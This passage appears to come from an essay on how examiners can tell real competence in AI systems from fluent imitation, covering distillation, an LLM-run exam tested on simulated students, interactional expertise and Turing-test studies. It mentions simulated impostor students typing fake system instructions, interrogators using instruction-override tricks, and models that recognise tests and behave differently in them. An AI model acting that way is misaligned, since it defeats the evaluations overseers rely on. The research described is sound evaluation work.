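A model trained on another model's answers can gain real competence. In the last row of the table, the larger LLaMA closed 7 of the 11 points between itself and ChatGPT after training on 6,000 ChatGPT answers of the right kind. All of these models are now out of date, but in January 2025 the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek reported large gains in mathematics for small models trained on the written reasoning of its R1 model. An examiner therefore can't infer much from how a developer trained a system. She should expect real competence in fields that the training covered heavily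 and possibly only the style of it elsewhere, which is a good reason to test fields that the developer doesn't advertise.

### A subject that exists only in the prompt

Challen and Zilles (2026), in *Scalable Conversational Assessment*, built a chat-based exam for university students and tested it first on simulated students. The exam uses two copies of GPT-5.2, one as an interviewer and the other as a hidden evaluator. The interviewer talks to the student. The evaluator has the reference answers and the rubric, tells the interviewer what to ask next, and gives the grade. The interviewer is not supposed to see the reference answers, so that a student can't coax them out of it.

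GPT-4o played the students. A model told to play a student who knows nothing about the Turing test may still give informed answers, because its training data covers the subject. Challen and Zilles therefore invented the "Korvath Procedure", a method for deciding whether a simulated ecosystem can sustain itself, with a fictional founder and a fictional 2011 paper. Each student's prompt contained all, some or none of the procedure's details.

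Five of the 11 students cooperated, and their knowledge ranged from complete to none. The other six knew nothing and tried to pass anyway. One confidently invented answers, another demanded the answers so that it could repeat them, and a third typed fake system instructions. All 11 received the intended grade, from Excellent for the best student to Unsatisfactory for all six impostors.

However, Challen and Zilles had revised the system until it produced these grades, so the result shows only that they could tune it to these 11 students. Even if the system graded 11 new students correctly, that would only rule out a misgrading rate above about 24%.

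A student added later exposed a fault. This "prompted knower" knew all the facts but gave them one at a time, and only when asked. Under the rubric, only students who volunteer what they know can get the top grade, so this one should have received at most Satisfactory, but it received Excellent. The evaluator had let reference terms into its guidance, the interviewer used them in its questions, and the student then earned credit for ideas that the interviewer had supplied. A grader that read the whole transcript afterwards gave Needs Improvement, two grades lower.

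It isn't clear which grade was wrong. The prompted knower did know everything, so Excellent was an accurate measure of its knowledge. But a student who repeats terms from the questions can produce much the same transcript, so the transcript didn't justify the grade. An examiner of an AI system faces the same ambiguity whenever her question contains part of the answer. If she asks whether a patient's pain could come from a ruptured spleen, a "yes" is very weak evidence of competence. She can start with an open question, note which terms she introduced, and give credit for those only if the examinee then uses them in a way her questions didn't suggest.

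The same leniency appeared with real students. Eleven people on a course about AI made 41 attempts, and 20 of the 40 grades were Excellent. When Claude Fable 5 reread the transcripts without seeing the grades, it awarded Excellent twice and matched only 35% of the original grades exactly. GPT-5.2 also reread the transcripts, and it agreed with Claude on 65% of them but with its own live grades on only about a third, so the change of model wasn't the main reason for the difference. A grader that has just steered the conversation seems to lose track of who said what. Challen and Zilles acknowledge that the comparison can't show which grades were right, because nobody knew the students' true level.

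The Korvath Procedure is fictional, so the bluffers knew nothing about it, and the evaluator had a full answer key. But a language model that bluffs about a real subject such as coal chemistry has probably read a great deal about it. The cooperative students also differed mainly in how many facts their prompts contained, so the test separates students who know more from those who know less. It doesn't address the harder problem of telling whether a student can apply a rule or only recite it, the gap that the potemkin experiment found. A fictional subject could test that too, if it had rules and the examiner asked about cases that nobody had written down.

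### Talking like a physicist

Sociologists have studied a related question in people. Collins (2016), in *Studies of Expertise and Experience*, distinguishes two kinds of specialist. A contributory expert can do the work of a field, such as building part of a gravitational-wave detector. An interactional expert has learned the field's language by spending years among its practitioners but has never done the work. Collins's main example is himself. He has followed gravitational-wave physicists for more than 40 years and can discuss their subject technically with them, but has never built their apparatus or done their calculations.

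Collins and his colleague Robert Evans test this kind of fluency with imitation games, in which someone with an expertise questions one person who shares it and another who pretends to. In the gravitational-wave version, Collins and a real physicist answered seven questions. Seven of the nine expert judges could not tell which was which.

A result like that needs a control, since the judges may have been bad at the game. *The Modified Imitation Game* describes one from an earlier study of blindness. In the main condition, a blind judge questions a blind person and a sighted person who pretends to be blind. In the control, the judge and the honest respondent are sighted, and the pretender is blind. Blind people spend their lives hearing sighted people talk about seeing, so they should be much harder to catch. If judges catch the sighted pretenders but not the blind ones, the judges are detecting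 a real lack of fluency.

Collins argues that interactional expertise enables people to make sound technical judgments, so he doesn't regard it as bluffing. He says managers of large scientific projects and reviewers of papers depend on it because they rarely practise the specialties they assess. Good questions can therefore distinguish an interactional expert from a fluent imitator, whose answers are wrong.

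Adversarial questions can't distinguish an interactional expert from a practitioner. *Expertise in evidence-based medicine* summarises the definition of an interactional expert as someone who can discuss a field so well that conversation alone doesn't distinguish them from someone who contributes to it. If an AI system passes such a conversation about physics, the examiner has learned that it talks and judges like a physicist, but she has no evidence yet that it can build a detector. To get that evidence, she has to set it some of the work. She can do this during the questioning in fields where the product is text, such as a proof, a contract or a program.

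Language models are a problem for Collins's theory that fluency comes from living among a field's practitioners. In 2016 he still called fluent speech by computers "a distant dream", but models have since become fluent from training on text. He may still be right about some of what text leaves out. One of his examples is the journal paper that looks like all the others but that everyone in the field ignores. A specialist could test for this knowledge by asking an examinee which published results her colleagues no longer take seriously, and why.

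### Seeming human is a different target

The imitation game has also returned to its original form, with a machine as the pretender. In *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026), 284 people took turns as interrogator and witness. For five minutes, each interrogator exchanged messages with a person and a machine at once, then had to say which was the person. A later experiment with other participants lasted 15 minutes. Some of the models received a persona, which told them to write like an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. The table shows how often interrogators took the machine for the human:

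| Machine | 5 minutes | 15 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 73% | – |
| GPT-5 with persona | – | 59% |
| Llama 3.1 405B with persona | 56% | 56% |
| Llama 3.1 405B without persona | 38% | – |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 36% | – |
| ELIZA | 23% | 17% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 21% | – |

Two comparisons show that the verdict doesn't track competence. GPT-4o did no better than ELIZA, Weizenbaum's 1960s program that follows simple rules, despite having vastly more knowledge. And the persona doubled GPT-4.5's success without teaching it any physics or law.

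Interrogators in Jones and Bergen's Turing test did best when they typed something bizarre or tried a standard trick for overriding a model's instructions, though the researchers caution that these interrogators may just have been more skilful than the rest. Questions about the weather or human experiences worked worst, perhaps because people have written so much about being in love that a model can easily do the same. Only 12% of games included questions about knowledge or reasoning. Not knowing something was one of the most reliable reasons for judging a witness human, so expert answers in every field would reveal a machine. Jones and Bergen suggest that the test measures humanlikeness rather than intelligence.

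A Finnish follow-up study shows how badly judges' ideas about machines can mislead them. Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, expected ChatGPT 5.2 to do worse in Finnish, which has less training data than English and a wide gap between its written and spoken forms. Of 36 judges, 17 identified the human, 16 picked the machine and 3 were undecided. Because the sample is small, the result is also consistent with judges being right about two times in three, so saying that ChatGPT "passed" overstates it.

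Judges cited colloquial Finnish as a sign of a human author 23 times. Two of those judgments were right, 15 were wrong and 6 were undecided. In earlier imitation games between people, language had been the best clue because outsiders make mistakes in local speech, which a model doesn't do. Questions that drew on the known limits of language models worked better, though there were only 24 of them.

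Questioning did expose a model in at least one earlier game from the same research tradition. Segersven and Henttonen cite a game about rock climbing in which the model knew the slang and the facts but couldn't speak convincingly about fear or the discipline of training. This showed that it wasn't a climber, but it would be a poor reason to distrust its advice on knots.

### Specialists, laypeople and models as examiners

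Lay examiners do badly when they go by style. The crowd workers mistook a confident-looking layout for knowledge, and the Finnish judges thought slang was a sign that they were talking to a human. Experience with AI doesn't reliably help. In *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?* (Jones and Bergen, 2023), people who knew more about language models were better at detecting them. In the 2026 experiments, neither knowledge of the models nor frequent use of chatbots made a consistent difference. Perhaps what people had learned about GPT-4 no longer applied to its successors.

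Shared knowledge of a subject may help more. University students, who could ask each other about campus life, identified the human in 55% of games against Llama with its persona, compared with 35% for a general online sample. But the students did better with nearly every kind of question, so campus knowledge may not explain the difference. They still mistook GPT-4.5 with its persona for the human in 69% of games.

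Specialists have a clearer advantage at finding wrong answers, such as the acidosis mistake in Peskoff and Stewart's survey, but that survey had no lay examiners for comparison. Gudibande and colleagues recommend expert graders because of what the crowd missed, though they didn't try any. The advantage is therefore very plausible, but these studies don't measure its size.

Several new experiments use models as examiners, alone or alongside people. *Beyond pass or fail* (2026) has human and GPT-5 interrogators judge answers written by people and by GPT-5. *Inverse Turing Bench* (2026) gives model judges 557 pairs of conversations from Jones and Bergen's games. In *Generalizing the Turing Test to Interactive Agents* (2026), one model questions another and must decide whether it is talking to a copy of itself or to an imitator that has had the chance to practise on a real copy. These designs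 are attractive because the experimenters always know who wrote the text. But a judge who is excellent at identifying the writer may still be unable to tell good chemistry from bad.

### From good answers to good work

Someone who buys an AI system usually wants it to do a job, so the most useful kind of validity would be a link between the examiner's verdict and later performance. Some evidence from the imitation models suggests that a favourable impression doesn't carry over to performance. Gudibande and colleagues removed coding prompts from the crowdworkers' comparison because the workers couldn't judge code. The copies that impressed the workers on the other prompts showed no improvement on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems.

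Structured interviews predict people's job performance moderately well, probably because abilities tend to go together in people. A candidate who explains a method well has usually used it, but an examiner can't assume that a language model's explanations and abilities are linked in the same way.

Length makes prediction harder still. Suppose a probe correctly finds that a system gets 95% of the questions in a field right, and that a job in the field consists of 20 steps, each about as hard as one question. If the errors are independent and nobody corrects them, the system completes

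$$0.95^{20}=36\%$$

of the jobs without a mistake. If it notices and repairs four out of five of its errors, each step succeeds 99% of the time and the figure rises to 82%. Two systems with the same score under questioning could therefore differ greatly at work, depending on how well they check themselves. A probe can sample that ability by giving the examinee a long piece of its own work with a known error in it and asking for a review, without saying that anything is wrong.

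Performance under questioning should be most closely linked to competence in jobs that consist largely of talk, like those of Collins's managers and reviewers. Asking a system to assess a grant proposal tests it on a small sample of a reviewer's work, while asking it to explain welding doesn't test it on any of a welder's.

A test can also mislead if the system can detect that it is being tested. Developers have found that some recent models recognise test situations and sometimes behave differently in them, so it is better to use questions that look like ordinary requests.

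### The comparisons that are missing

None of these experiments had specialists, laypeople and models each question the same examinees, whose strengths and gaps were already known. None compared how well cross-examination, drilling down and foils distinguish a fluent imitator from a competent system. Gudibande and colleagues had suitable pairs of models but asked no follow-up questions. Challen and Zilles asked follow-up questions but knew their examinees' true level only for an invented subject.

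An experiment could close much of this gap. Researchers would train a small model on a stronger model's answers in 20 of 40 fields, and on general conversation in the stronger model's style for the other 20. Tests with answer keys would confirm which fields the small model had improved in. Examiners who didn't know which fields these were would then ask ten questions per field and sort the 40 fields into strong and weak. The results would give a detection rate and a false alarm rate for each kind of examiner and each kind of question.

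Testing whether the examiners' verdicts predict how well the system does real work needs a separate study. The examiners would have to record their verdicts first. The system would then do a few hundred ordinary jobs in the same fields, graded by people who hadn't seen the verdicts. The study would be expensive, mostly because of the graders, and would have to finish before the developer replaced the model.
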